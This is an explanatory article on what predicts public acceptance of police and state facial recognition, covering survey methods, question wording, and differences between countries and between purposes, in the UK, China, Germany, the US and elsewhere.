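# What predicts public consent to AI used by the state, and when consent breaks

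## What is public consent to state AI, and how is it measured?

Governments use artificial intelligence to identify and watch people. Border agencies screen passenger records for suspects, roadside cameras log number plates, and police forces run facial recognition software, which compares a face in an image with stored face images and reports likely matches. When ministers or police chiefs speak of public consent to such systems, they usually mean that most people accept them and continue to do so. Most of the research on that acceptance concerns police facial recognition, and most of it comes from Britain and the United States, with very little from much of the rest of the world.

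### How police use facial recognition

Facial recognition software converts the face in a photograph into a string of numbers, does the same for every image in a database, and scores how similar the photograph is to each one. Someone chooses a match threshold, the score above which the system reports a match. The UK's National Physical Laboratory examined the Metropolitan Police's software at a threshold of 0.6, according to Futurescot's *Survey results show public split over use of live facial recognition technology*. A lower threshold finds more of the people the police are looking for, but also flags more people who merely resemble them. Because a match is an estimate of likeness, an officer still has to assess it.

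*Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025), by the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, describes three ways police in England and Wales use the software. The first is retrospective facial recognition, which officers use after an event. They compare a picture of a suspect, perhaps from a shop camera or a witness's phone, with custody images, the photographs police keep of people they have arrested. Every force in England and Wales can do this through the Police National Database.

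Live facial recognition uses a camera, often on a van, to scan the face of everyone who passes and compare it in real time with a watchlist, the set of face images the system searches for. The Metropolitan Police fills its watchlists mainly with custody images and sometimes adds high-risk missing people. As of May 2025, it sent the vans out about four times a week, for four to seven hours each time. The system blurs passers-by on the operators' screen within half a second and deletes images that match nobody. When it finds a match, it alerts a nearby officer, who approaches the person to check their identity.

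The newest use is operator-initiated facial recognition. An officer who has stopped someone photographs them on a phone and searches a police database to identify them, without having to take them into custody first.

Live facial recognition is the hardest case for consent because the cameras capture everyone on a street, and nearly all of them are of no interest to the police. A retrospective search starts from a crime and a picture of one suspect, and an operator-initiated search starts from a person already talking to an officer.

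### Acceptance, support, trust and consent

British police describe their authority as "policing by consent". The idea, usually traced to the founding of the Metropolitan Police in 1829, is that officers hold their powers because the public at large approves of them. This is a collective notion. A person under arrest cannot opt out of it, and neither can a shopper who walks past a camera van. The Home Office gives the principle as its reason for polling the public on facial recognition at all: if approval is what police power rests on, the ministry needs to know whether a new technology is wearing it away. (Whether a majority's approval could ever make such monitoring right is a separate question, and a philosophical one.)

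In medicine and data protection, consent means informed agreement that the person could have withheld. Opinion polls cannot establish this, because respondents may know almost nothing about the system and cannot keep their faces out of a scan by answering "no". Polls measure several weaker things. Acceptance means saying that a use is acceptable, whether out of enthusiasm or indifference. Support means favouring the use. Trust is a belief about whoever runs the system, and it can differ from both. In a January 2026 survey of 1,001 people in England and Wales, reported by Policing Insight, almost 80% felt comfortable with the police using facial recognition to look for people on watchlists, but only around 55% trusted the police with the technology. On those figures, roughly a quarter of the public is comfortable with this use but unsure about trusting the police with it. Because trust and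 support can differ, Bradford, Yesberg and colleagues (2020), in *Live facial recognition*, measured trust in the London police separately and used it to predict support.

*Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026), a review of online age checks, warns that acceptance surveys may measure theoretical attitudes that reveal little about how people will act when they encounter the technology. It adds that such surveys cannot separate well-placed trust from misplaced trust. Both warnings also apply to surveys about police AI. If the public had been misled about a system's accuracy, a large majority could still accept it.

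### Who answers

How well a survey's percentages describe a country depends on how its respondents were recruited. In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection, so statisticians can estimate how far the result is likely to be from the true figure. The Home Office survey is the best recent example on this subject. The ministry's contractor used a standing panel of 22,029 people recruited by sampling home addresses. Of these, 19,314 lived in England and Wales and were eligible. The contractor invited 9,676 of them, chosen at random within groups defined by ethnicity, gender, age and region. Of those invited, 3,920 people aged 16 and over (40%) completed the questionnaire online between 6 and 24 January 2025.

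The contractor then weighted the answers to match official population figures for gender, age and region. People aged 16 to 24 made up 10.8% of those who replied but 15.2% of the weighted sample, so each of them counts for about 1.4 people. Weighting reduces precision. The Home Office puts the effective sample at 2,706, which implies a margin of error a little under two percentage points either way on the main results. The margin is much wider for smaller groups. The contractor invited extra people from ethnic minorities, but only 207 respondents were Black, so the margin for them is about seven points either way even before weighting.

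The margin of error accounts only for chance differences between the sample and the population. Three in five people invited did not reply, and everyone invited had earlier agreed to join a survey panel. If people who distrust the state are also less willing to fill in its questionnaires, weighting by age and region will not correct for their underrepresentation.

Cheaper surveys do not select people at random. In a quota sample, the pollster recruits whoever is available until the numbers by age, sex and region match the population. Steinacker, Meckel and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Recognition*, used a variant called "river" sampling to survey 6,633 people in China, Germany, Britain and the United States. They recruited respondents through more than 100 phone apps that offered vouchers, extra features or a small payment for taking a survey. The method misses people who are offline, and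 this survey also missed everyone over 65. The researchers say their sample was probably slightly younger and more technology-savvy than the population. They also report margins of error of about 2.5 points, which should be read with some caution because the formula assumes random selection. One advantage of the method is that people agreed to take part before they knew the topic, so nobody joined because they felt strongly about facial recognition.

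### What they are asked

Even with a good sample, the result of a survey depends heavily on how its questions are worded. In the Home Office's questionnaire for *Public Attitudes to Police Use of Facial Recognition Technology*, for example, respondents ticked benefits from one list and concerns from another, then said whether they supported or opposed the use of facial recognition in policing. Overall, 64% supported it, though only 14% did so strongly, and 11% opposed it. The remaining quarter took no side.

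Next came short scenarios, one for each use of the technology, with a different scale of answers.

| Use described to respondents | Always acceptable | Usually | Sometimes | Never | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective, to identify a suspect | 36% | 45% | 16% | 1% | 2% |
| Live, to find suspects | 24% | 35% | 29% | 8% | 4% |
| Live, to find vulnerable people | 31% | 35% | 26% | 5% | 4% |
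| Operator-initiated, to check identity | 17% | 32% | 34% | 11% | 5% |

(Rounding keeps some rows from adding up to 100.)

The same answers can be used to report high or low acceptance, depending on which responses are counted. For live use against suspects, 24% of people find it always acceptable, and 59% find it always or usually acceptable. The Home Office summary adds the first three columns and reports that 88% find it acceptable.

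The 88% deserves the most suspicion, because the scale has three answers for "acceptable" and only one for "unacceptable". Someone who would allow live cameras only during a hunt for a terrorist has to choose "sometimes acceptable", and so is counted in the 88%, because there is no "usually unacceptable" option. Of the 8% who chose "never", only 30% still rejected live cameras for every crime listed in the next question.

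The scenario itself is slanted, because respondents were judging a system that works properly. It describes a van, a watchlist, an alert about a "potential match" and an officer who reviews the match before approaching. It leaves out what happens when the match is wrong and what happens to everyone else's images.

The 64% is a sounder guide to general opinion, because its scale has equal numbers of positive and negative answers and a middle option. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, repeats the figure in a briefing. *Law enforcement use of biometrics facial recognition*, a Home Office consultation paper on a new legal framework, calls the survey's findings encouraging and says there are indications of support for police use "with the necessary safeguards". However, none of the survey questions the Home Office has published was about safeguards.

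Older polls have also been cited selectively. The Home Office cites a 2019 survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, as showing that around 70% of the UK population support police use of facial recognition in criminal investigations. Steinacker and colleagues cite the same survey as showing that 49% supported police use with appropriate safeguards and 55% wanted restrictions on it. Either citation alone would give a reader the wrong idea of the survey.

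### Two surveys in Scotland

Two surveys in the first half of 2025 asked people in Scotland about police use of facial recognition, and their results differed widely. The first, in January, questioned 2,582 adults on a polling panel for the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner, an independent official who oversees how police use biometric data. *Public Attitudes to Police Use of Biometric Data* (2025) reports that 72% agreed with police using technology in public spaces to identify people who may be wanted, and 17% disagreed. Police Scotland ran the second survey from 10 April to 4 May, as part of a "national conversation" on whether to adopt live facial recognition, which it did not yet use. In that survey, 49% were comfortable with the idea and 48% were uncomfortable.

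The Scottish Police Authority's *National Conversation on Live Facial Recognition* (2025) shows the difference in recruitment. The Authority, which oversees the force, and Police Scotland put the questionnaire on their websites and publicised it on social media, and special interest groups shared it with their networks. Anybody could fill it in, and 2,694 responses came back. The Authority says the sample does not represent the Scottish population. Gordon McCreadie, the detective who oversees biometrics at Police Scotland, said it was very difficult to tell who had completed the questionnaire.

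People who seek out a questionnaire on live facial recognition tend to have a view about it already. StopWatch, a campaign group, told its readers that it was imperative to voice "unwavering opposition" and complained that questions about being "comfortable" made the process look more open than it was. Supporters of the police could organise just as easily, and nobody knows the balance between the two groups. Weighting could not have corrected for this, because volunteers differ from other people in how much they care about the subject, which the census doesn't record. Men made up 53% of the respondents, for example, and in the Commissioner's poll men were less favourable than women (67% against 77%), but correcting for that would move the result by less than a point, while the gap between the two surveys is 23 points.

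Some of the gap probably comes from wording. The Commissioner's question named a purpose, finding wanted people, and didn't use the phrase "live facial recognition". Police Scotland's main question used the phrase but named no purpose beyond "the delivery of policing". When Police Scotland's survey then described specific uses (in nightlife districts, in searches for missing people and at large indoor events), comfort rose to about 60% for each. Naming a purpose may therefore account for about half the gap, though this estimate is rough and the two surveys named different purposes.

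A self-selected sample can show a rise like the one from 49% to 60%, because the same people answered both questions and whatever made them unusual was present both times. It can also reveal reasons and objections that a pollster would not have thought to list, but not the share of Scots who hold them. The written comments were less representative still. Futurescot reported that their main message was that police should not use the technology at all, although half of the respondents had said they were comfortable. Writing a comment takes more effort than ticking a box, and opponents seem to have been more willing to do it.

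Despite these limits, a deputy chief constable later described the results for the three particular uses as "really positive for us", in Futurescot's *Police Scotland to press ahead with live facial recognition technology*. Futurescot also misreported the better poll, saying that support for the technology had risen from 66% to 72% once people considered specific uses. In fact 66% was the Commissioner's result in 2021 and 72% the result in 2025.

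### Experiments inside surveys

Comparing two polls can only suggest that wording or purpose mattered, because the polls differ in other ways too. In a survey experiment, researchers give randomly chosen groups different information or scenarios. Since chance alone decides who sees what, any difference in the answers beyond sampling noise comes from the difference in the text. For *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025), researchers asked a nationally representative sample of Finns about the computer screening of passengers who cross EU borders, and what rate of false alarms would be justified in the search for criminals and terrorists. They randomly assigned each respondent to questions about either air or sea travel to see whether the setting changed the answer. The weakness of the method is that people respond to a paragraph on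 a screen and may feel differently at the airport.

People may also not say what they think. *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) defines social desirability bias as withholding the truth for fear that others will judge or punish you. On policing, people might feel pressure to give the respectable answer, that they back the police.

Researchers use list experiments to try to get around this by hiding each person's answer, even from themselves. Half the respondents, chosen at random, see a list of harmless statements and say how many they agree with, but not which ones. The other half see the same list plus the sensitive statement. Suppose the first group agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.7. Random assignment makes the groups otherwise alike, so the extra 0.6 must come from the sensitive statement, and the researchers estimate that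 60% agree with it. They can then ask other people directly and see whether more of them say they agree.

This method is less precise than a direct question. With 1,000 people in each group and a typical spread of answers, the estimate has a margin of about nine points either way, compared with about two for a direct question to all 2,000. The method also assumes, as *Hidden Topics* (2026) states, that the sensitive statement does not change how people answer the harmless ones and that people report their totals truthfully. *Eliciting Information from Sensitive Survey Questions* (2020) argues that the second assumption often fails and that the resulting error can be serious. A person who agrees with every statement on the list would reveal their answer to the sensitive one by reporting the full count, so they may report a lower number.

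*Body‐Worn Cameras and Policing* applied the technique to police body-worn cameras. It found significant social desirability bias in answers about letting officers decide when to switch the camera on and about restricting access to footage of suspects with mental illness. The researchers concluded that polls may overstate support for the cameras, and advised officials not to use polls to gauge citizens' true support. It is uncertain how far this applies to facial recognition, because the bias appeared on particular rules for using the cameras, and the Home Office survey was conducted online, with no interviewer listening. Similar bias may inflate a majority by a few points, but there is little reason to think that the true figure behind the 64% is below half.

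### What respondents know

Respondents' lack of knowledge is probably a bigger problem for measuring consent than insincere answers. In the Home Office survey, half of the respondents had heard a lot or a fair amount about facial recognition in general, but only 25% had heard that much about police use of it. Another 41% had heard a little, 22% hardly anything, and 11% had never heard of police using it. Among those who knew that the police used it somewhere, only 11% had seen or heard of it in their own area, most often through social media. Fewer than a third of that group had learned of it from a police van.

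The share of people who had heard a lot or a fair amount varied by use. It was 26% for retrospective searches, 22% for live cameras looking for criminals, 14% for live cameras looking for vulnerable people, and 12% for operator-initiated checks. The Home Office expects that attitudes could change as people learn more, but does not say in which direction.

Consent, in its strict sense, requires that people know what they are agreeing to. Before taking the survey, 34% of respondents had never heard of operator-initiated checks. Their opinions count as much as anyone else's in the published percentages, but rest on little more than a one-sentence description and a three-sentence scenario that the Home Office helped to write.

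## How much does acceptance differ between countries?

The most detailed comparison of acceptance covers China, Germany, Britain and the United States, and uses the app-based survey of 6,633 people from August and September 2019. *Between security and convenience* (Kostka, Steinacker and Meckel, 2021) gives the fullest account of the results. It leaves out the 8% of respondents who had never heard of facial recognition and analyses the other 6,099, between 1,409 and 1,628 people per country. General acceptance of the technology was highest in China, where 67% accepted it and 9% opposed it, and lowest in Germany, where 38% accepted it and 31% opposed it. In Britain, 50% accepted it and 22% opposed it, and in the United States, 48% accepted it and 25% opposed it. About a quarter or more in every country took neither side.

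The general question does not mention the police or the state, so some respondents may have been thinking about unlocking a phone. The researchers also asked separately about private and government use.

| Share who accept | China | UK | US | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition in general | 67% | 50% | 48% | 38% |
| Private use | 71% | 50% | 52% | 33% |
| Government use | 51% | 42% | 37% | 38% |

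China's lead in acceptance of facial recognition shrinks when the question is about government use, from 29 points to 13 over Germany and from 17 to 9 over Britain. Acceptance in China was 16 points lower on that question, while Germans answered both questions much the same way. About half of Chinese people accept facial recognition by the state, so the often-quoted 67% is too high for government use.

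Steinacker and colleagues give slightly lower figures for what seems to be the same question: 50% in China, 39% in Britain, 37% in Germany and 35% in the United States. The figures are probably lower because they did not exclude people who had never heard of the technology. They also print the question, which asks about facial recognition "in public" without naming the government, so a respondent could have had a shop's cameras in mind. In China, 22% of respondents were opposed, more than twice as many as on the general question. In Germany and the United States, slightly more respondents opposed the technology than accepted it.

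If the samples were random, a gap between two countries would have to be about 3.5 points to stand out from chance, so Germany and the United States are too close to rank on acceptance of government use. Kostka and colleagues name the United States as the least accepting country in their results but name Germany in their discussion, which may be why later accounts swap the two.

The World Values Survey, a long-running academic study with its own respondents, supports the same order. Kostka and colleagues cite its finding that 43% of people in China thought their government should "definitely" be entitled to watch public places with video cameras, compared with 35% in Britain, 26% in Germany and 23% in the United States. These figures leave out people who said "probably", and they concern ordinary video surveillance, which does not identify people by their faces.

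### Which operator people accept

Respondents to the 2019 survey were also asked who should manage facial recognition. The percentages in each column add up to more than 100, so they could evidently accept more than one operator.

| Operator accepted | China | UK | US | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central government | 60% | 47% | 35% | 37% |
| Private company | 17% | 20% | 30% | 15% |
| Public-private partnership | 53% | 51% | 48% | 58% |

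China was the only country where central government was the most accepted operator. In the other three countries, more people accepted a partnership between the state and a company than either of them alone. Americans were the most open to private companies, although fewer than a third accepted them. Private companies supply almost all state surveillance technology, but Kostka and colleagues suspect that many respondents did not know this. People who rejected a company as the operator may not have realised that a company had probably built the government's system too.

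### One survey behind several papers

Later publications appear to confirm the ranking of the four countries, but they use the same respondents. Kostka's *Digital doubters in different political and cultural contexts* combines three older surveys. The one on facial recognition, from August and September 2019, has 6,633 respondents: 1,651 in China, 1,677 in Germany, 1,685 in Britain and 1,620 in the United States. A footnote in the article lists *Under big brother's watchful eye* (Kostka, Steinacker and Meckel, 2023) among the earlier publications of the data. That paper adds interviews from China and Germany to the same survey data.

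So the ranking rests on a single seven-year-old survey, which is not directly comparable with newer national polls. In 2019, 42% of British respondents accepted government use, while the Home Office's 2025 figure for police use was 64%. The two figures come from different questions and different kinds of sample, so the gap does not show that acceptance has grown.

The app-based survey also missed more of the population in China than in the other three countries, because internet access was less widespread there in 2019. Respondents may have had different technologies in mind, too. A fifth of German respondents said they had seen facial recognition in streets and railway stations, although only one German station, Berlin Südkreuz, had tried it by then. The researchers think these respondents confused it with ordinary video cameras, even though the questionnaire explained the difference.

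### What goes together with acceptance

Kostka and colleagues ran an ordered logistic regression for each country to find out how people who accept facial recognition differ from those who do not. The regression treats the five possible answers as steps from strong opposition to strong acceptance. It estimates how the odds of a more accepting answer change with each characteristic, holding the others constant. The result is an odds ratio, where 1 means no difference. If half of one group accepts the technology, its odds are one to one. An odds ratio of 2 would make the odds two to one in another group, so about 67% of that group would accept it.

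Beliefs about the technology mattered more than age, education or ethnicity. People who thought it more reliable than other identification, such as fingerprints or identity cards, had about twice the odds of giving a more accepting answer (1.83 in Germany, 2.10 in Britain, 2.16 in China and 2.70 in the United States). For those who thought it increased security, the odds ratio was 3.01 in Germany, 2.3 in the United States and 2.0 in Britain. Respondents who expected privacy violations or discrimination were less accepting in all four countries.

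Older people were very slightly more accepting in Britain and the United States, and age made no detectable difference in China or Germany. Education made a difference only in Germany, where better-educated people were more accepting. Belonging to an ethnic minority had no detectable effect in any of the four countries, though the analysis grouped all of a country's minorities together, which could have hidden differences between them. High earners were more accepting than low earners in China, Britain and the United States, but in Germany their odds of acceptance were 41% lower.

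The odds ratio of 1.0 that the paper gives for security in China is almost certainly wrong. It would mean that the belief made no difference, yet the paper describes the effect as large and significant in all four countries. Steinacker and colleagues ran a similar regression on the same survey and found a coefficient of 0.78 for security in China. Raising *e* to that power gives an odds ratio of about 2.2, with a margin of error from roughly 1.8 to 2.7. Their regression predicts acceptance in public places and includes different control variables, so it cannot supply the correct figure. But it suggests that 1.0 is a misprint, and that the belief matters about as much in China as elsewhere.

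In the same regression, the odds of a more accepting answer across the four countries were about one-thirteenth as high among people who said that facial recognition threatened their privacy as among people who said it did not. The figure was about one-eighth in China and one-seventeenth in Germany. By comparison, an age difference of forty years changed the odds by a factor of less than 1.2.

The contrast is somewhat less impressive than it looks because these are only associations. A person who dislikes facial recognition for any reason is likely to tick "privacy violations" and leave "security" blank when a questionnaire offers both. Part of the link may come from measuring one attitude twice, a problem that doesn't apply to age.

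People who thought that facial recognition increased surveillance were more likely to accept it in Germany and less likely to accept it in China. The word "surveillance" seems to have meant different things to different people, and Kostka suggests that some respondents associated it with public safety.

### Why acceptance is high in China and low in Germany

The answers to other questions in the 2019 survey, which Steinacker and colleagues report, help to test the usual explanations.

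| Share of respondents | China | UK | US | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think facial recognition increases security | 62% | 62% | 64% | 54% |
| Think it increases convenience | 65% | 20% | 30% | 22% |
| Think it increases privacy violations | 31% | 39% | 44% | 48% |
| Trust government institutions "a lot" | 61% | 10% | 10% | 23% |
| Think their government has used surveillance against citizens in a negative way | 13% | 41% | 54% | 46% |
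| Don't know whether it has | 50% | 41% | 32% | 30% |

Expectations of convenience may help explain China's lead. Chinese respondents were at least twice as likely as those in the other countries to expect convenience, and those who did were more accepting. Expectations of security cannot explain the lead, because they were just as high in Britain and the United States. More than 78% of Chinese respondents had come across facial recognition on smartphones, compared with 59% of Americans. In Freie Universität Berlin's *The End of Anonymity?* (2020), Kostka attributes the high Chinese figure mainly to familiarity, giving the example of shops where customers pay by smiling into a camera. The regression only partly supports this. Frequent private use was associated with higher acceptance in China, but having seen the technology in many different places was not. Convenience is also more relevant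 to phones and payments than to policing, which fits the drop from 67% to 51% when the question was about government use.

Trust in the state may explain the rest of China's lead. Six in ten Chinese respondents trusted government institutions a lot, and about as many accepted facial recognition run by the central government. In their 2023 paper, Kostka and colleagues found that within the four countries, people who trusted government institutions were generally more willing to accept official use. But trust does not explain the order of the other three countries. Germans were more than twice as likely as Britons to trust their government a lot, but less likely to accept its use of facial recognition.

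In Germany, the survey found less strong opposition in the former East (9%) than in the west (15%), and overall acceptance was about the same (40% and 37%). With only 172 respondents in the east, these figures are imprecise, but they give no sign of greater resistance there. Kostka's explanation is that many easterners hope the technology will bring more order and stability. Germany's low acceptance is often attributed to its experience of the Nazi and East German police states, but that would suggest the strongest opposition in the east, where many people had lived under the second of them. Memory of the dictatorships may still shape opinion across the country through schools and public debate.

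#### Controlled information

Chinese respondents may also accept state monitoring because they hear little about its abuse. Xu, Kostka and Cao (2022), in *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China*, tested this with an experiment on a different technology, social credit. Social credit is a collection of Chinese schemes that record whether people and companies obey rules and keep agreements, then reward or punish them. People with poor records can lose access to trains, loans or government jobs.

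In 2019 the researchers randomly divided 750 students at three Chinese universities into four groups. One group read about a scheme punishing a drunk driver who had caused an accident, another read about it punishing a citizen who had criticised the government, a third read both accounts, and the fourth read neither. SCCEI's *Information Control and Public Support for China's Social Credit System*, a summary by a research centre at Stanford University, reports that average support for the system was 7.5 out of 10 and that learning about political repression lowered it by 12%, or about 0.9 points. Reading about the drunk driver made no difference. The fall was larger among students who got their information only from state media, perhaps because the news shocked them more.

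The researchers also read 646 reports on social credit from three major state media outlets. Only 2.8% were negative, and only one sentence in all of them mentioned possible political repression. In a separate national survey of 2,028 internet users, support was higher among people who knew about social credit through state media, though people who already trust the state may be more likely to follow its media.

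Controlled information thus accounts for some of the support. But even after the 12% fall, it would still stand at about 6.6 out of 10. One short text is admittedly a weak test against years of one-sided coverage, and the participants were elite students, who are hardly typical of the country. (Whether acceptance formed under censorship can count as consent at all is a separate question, taken up later.)

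*Knowing Is Disturbing*, by Guo and Kostka, reports a larger experiment on a topic closer to facial recognition. In June and July 2023, the researchers had 4,507 people across mainland China read about the daily life of a fictional character, Xiao Zhang. In some versions, a friend tells Xiao Zhang that cameras in stations and on roads capture everyone's movements and faces. In others, Xiao Zhang discovers that the authorities are recording his or her payments, journeys and chats. The rest mention no surveillance. The researchers also varied the story's details about online censorship. Respondents then rated how far they understood, accepted, supported and were satisfied with the practices, first as if they were Xiao Zhang and then in their own lives.

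Both kinds of surveillance lowered approval in the fictional case. When people judged real government practices, personal surveillance still had a clear effect, though less than half as large, but hearing that public cameras capture everyone's face did not detectably change their opinions. Guo and Kostka's 50 interviews before the experiment suggest why. One interviewee saw no difference between being watched by cameras and by other people in the street, and another said that only criminals would mind.

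Learning about abuse also lowers support in democracies. For *Authoritarian Surveillance and Public Support for Digital Governance Solutions* (2024), Karpa and Rochlitz ran experiments in Russia, Germany, Turkey, the United States and Estonia, with 2,462 respondents in Russia and 1,000 in each of the other countries, according to a conference abstract by Karpa. Telling people how a government could misuse its digital tools reduced support in both autocracies and democracies. Chinese respondents are therefore not unusual in how they react to such information, but they come across it less often than Germans or Americans, who can read about police misuse of surveillance in an ordinary newspaper.

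State messages can also move opinion in the government's favour. Fisman, Li and Miao (2025), in *Political Persuasion in the Information Age*, showed people in China short videos about a proposed public security law. Nationalist videos supporting the law cut the share willing to send the government critical feedback by 4.8 percentage points, and critical videos raised it by 6.6. By contrast, favourable information had no effect in the social credit experiment. Perhaps the students had already heard the official case for social credit so often that hearing it again made no difference.

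#### False answers and resignation

All of these figures depend on people in China saying what they think. Kostka and colleagues told respondents that their answers were anonymous, but acknowledge that some may have lied for fear of reprisals. Kostka suspects that Chinese respondents with doubts often chose the neutral answer, and so counts neutral answers as doubt along with opposition. By that measure, China still had the fewest doubters of facial recognition, at 34%, compared with 53% in Britain, 56% in the United States and 63% in Germany. That ranking depends on treating neutral answers the same way in every country. If every neutral answer in China was a disguised objection and every one elsewhere was sincere, opposition would be highest in China, at 34%, compared with 32% in Germany, 26% in the United States and 23% in Britain.

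Guo and Kostka tried to measure this caution by comparing the two sets of answers in their experiment. On average, people rated real government practices 4.9% more favourably than those in the story, which the researchers take as a sign of moderate self-censorship. The estimate misses anyone who was afraid to criticise surveillance even in fiction, so the true figure could be higher. It could also be lower, because people may sincerely judge their own situation more kindly than that of a character who has just discovered that someone is watching. The list experiments described earlier would be a better test, but the four-country survey asked its questions directly.

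Some Chinese respondents were still willing to express criticism. In addition to the 22% who opposed facial recognition in public, most of those who had heard of the technology did not accept private companies as operators; only 17% did. Criticising a company carries less risk than criticising the state, so this does not show that people were equally frank about the government. Answers about past surveillance are harder to interpret, because half of Chinese respondents said they did not know whether their government had used it against citizens in a negative way. Some probably had no information, and others may have found "don't know" the safest reply.

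Some acceptance may be resignation. According to Biometric Update's *Study finds factors behind a society’s acceptance of biometric surveillance*, Chinese interviewees for the 2023 paper expressed helplessness about companies and the state collecting their data. One said the information had already leaked before facial recognition arrived. An interviewee in Germany also expressed resignation, saying that the government "knows everything about me anyway". Someone who feels this way might well tick "accept" in a survey but prefer that the system did not exist.

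Similarly, in a 2019 Chinese survey of 6,100 people cited by Kostka and colleagues, 83% wanted more control over their data and 75% would have liked the option of using a traditional form of identification instead of facial recognition. So even if most people in China accept facial recognition, many would like to be able to refuse it.

### Beyond the four countries

The recent Canadian evidence covers only one region. O'Connor, Slane and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of facial recognition use by police in Canada*, surveyed a representative sample in and around Toronto. Most respondents approved of police using facial recognition for serious incidents or to identify a particular suspect. They were less comfortable with its use for minor incidents and for general surveillance. Those with a favourable view of the police were more comfortable overall. This resembles the British pattern,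 in which retrospective searches are more acceptable than live cameras. The survey does not show whether Canadians are more or less accepting than Britons or Americans, because the researchers did not ask all three the same questions. A separate survey compared Australia with Britain and the United States, and its results mainly concern who should be allowed to use the technology.

Outside the West and China, the research described here measures what changes people's minds more than how many accept facial recognition. The experiments in Russia and Turkey concerned digital government tools in general. In *Algorithmic Governance, Institutional Gaps, and Political Control in Central Asia*, Karpa describes a 2025 national survey experiment in Kazakhstan on when citizens support such tools, including facial recognition. Kazakhstan was an early adopter and, like China, has an authoritarian government,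 so it would be a useful check on whether high acceptance is specific to China.

Research on attitudes to AI as a whole is just as concentrated in a few countries. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 publications, of which 28.3% covered the United States, 9.6% Germany, 9.2% Britain and 8.4% China. Australia and Japan accounted for 6% each, and India and South Korea for 5.6% each. About a tenth compared several countries. Only 29 publications dealt with security. The reviewers searched with English terms, so they probably missed work in other languages.

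None of the cross-national studies of facial recognition or digital government discussed above includes a country in Latin America, Africa or South Asia. The World Values Survey covers countries in all three regions, but its question is about video surveillance, so the answers don't measure opinions on software that identifies people. The four-country ranking also can't be used to predict acceptance in these regions from whether a country is a democracy or an autocracy, because it includes only one autocracy and its three democracies differ by as much as 12 points.

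## Which purposes and places do people accept?

Acceptance seems to vary more between uses of facial recognition than between countries. In the four-country survey, the share who accepted government use ranged from 37% to 51%. In the Home Office survey of England and Wales, 81% accepted live cameras at airports, but 37% accepted them in residential streets.

Acceptance also depends on the type of search. Retrospective searches were at least sometimes acceptable to 97% of respondents, live cameras looking for vulnerable people to 91%, live cameras looking for suspects to 88%, and operator-initiated checks to 84%. Without those who answered "sometimes", the order is the same but the range is much wider, from 81% for retrospective searches to 50% for operator-initiated checks.

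Surprisingly, operator-initiated checks come last, behind even the cameras that scan everyone, probably because respondents read little about why the check was needed. In the retrospective scenario, the police have a picture of a suspect from a crime scene, whereas in the operator-initiated one, an officer "comes across a person in the street" and wants to know who they are for unspecified reasons. When the Home Office then listed specific circumstances, more people found the check always or usually acceptable: 73% if the person might harm themselves or others, 72% if the officer suspected an offence, and 67% if the person might be missing. Even for someone who refused to give their details, the figure was 57%, above the 50% for the general description.

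The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, found a similar effect in an online survey of 3,216 people across the UK in February 2025. After reading when officers may use these checks, 52% of respondents said they felt more comfortable with them and 7% less comfortable. But the text they read set limits as well as giving reasons, so either could have reassured them.

### The seriousness of the offence

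The Home Office listed 12 offences and asked respondents to tick those for which a search would be acceptable, for both retrospective and live searches. Respondents ticked terrorism, murder and sexual violence most often. Fewer ticked fraud and antisocial behaviour, but most people still did. Retrospective searches had slightly more support than live ones for every type of crime. This suggests that live cameras had so much less support in the general question partly because the live scenario did not mention any crime.

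Respondents to the ICO survey rated each purpose separately. Comfort was 83% for finding terrorism suspects, 82% for murder investigations, 78% for theft or burglary and 71% for public disorder. The drop from terrorism to burglary may be only five points partly because these figures count anyone who was at least "somewhat" comfortable.

The differences are larger in the United States. *Public Perceptions Can Guide Regulation of Public Facial Recognition* (Kugler, 2023), published in a Columbia University law journal, reports three studies. In the first, in October 2022, 958 adults from an online panel rated 15 government uses in random order, on a scale from "very uncomfortable" to "very comfortable" with no middle option. The study used quotas to match the sample to the census on age, sex, region, education, race and ethnicity.

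| Use described to respondents | Comfortable |
|---|---|
| Searching all of a city's cameras live for a missing child | over 80% |
| Identifying a murder suspect from a shop's camera | 78.3% |
| Scanning an airport live for security threats | 77.6% |
| Identifying a car thief from a shop's camera | 71.8% |
| Searching all of a city's cameras live for a car thief | 68.5% |
| Identifying a witness to a murder from a shop's camera | 62.9% |
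| Scanning a marathon crowd live for people with outstanding warrants | 53.9% |
| Identifying jaywalkers in order to fine them | 41.2% |

Comfort was 6.5 points lower when the crime was a car theft instead of a murder, and 15.4 points lower when the person being identified was a witness to the murder instead of the suspect. Both crimes took place outside the same kind of shop, so the scenarios differed mainly in the offence and the person's role in it. People seem to care about both how serious the crime is and whether the person being identified has done something wrong.

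Acceptance also falls more steeply when a survey includes more trivial offences. The least serious offence on the ICO's list was public disorder. Kugler also asked about jaywalking, and most people were uncomfortable with that use.

Survey results differ most on predicting crime. The ICO found that 65% were comfortable with police using facial recognition to find people they suspected were about to commit a crime. *Public Perceptions of U.S. Government Uses of Artificial Intelligence* (Boudreaux, Yeung and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 2,841 American adults for the Department of Homeland Security, found that 23% supported using facial recognition to determine whether someone "appears likely to commit a crime" and 47% opposed it. The tasks are very different, because the British question was about finding people the police already suspected, while the American one was about using software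 to judge a person's intentions from their face.

### The people who said "never"

In the Home Office survey, 8% of respondents (306 people) said live cameras for suspects were "never acceptable". When later asked about specific offences, 54% of this group accepted the cameras for murder, 52% for terrorism and 49% for sexual violence. Fewer accepted them for violent crime causing injury (39%), possession of weapons (35%) or stalking and harassment (34%). Another 30% still said "never" for every offence, and 7% were unsure. Because the group is small, each figure could be off by six or seven points.

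The Home Office describes these people as opposed "in principle" and concludes that many of them still see the value of live cameras against severe crime. If so, their opposition was weak. But the survey may also have prompted them to select offences. The question, "For which offences do you think this would be acceptable?", assumes that there are some, and the answer list had 12 offences but only one option for rejecting them all. Respondents had also just ticked offences on the same list for retrospective searches.

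Respondents favoured the gravest crimes, a pattern that random ticking would not produce. But this does not show that they approved, because a reluctant person who felt obliged to tick something would probably choose murder too.

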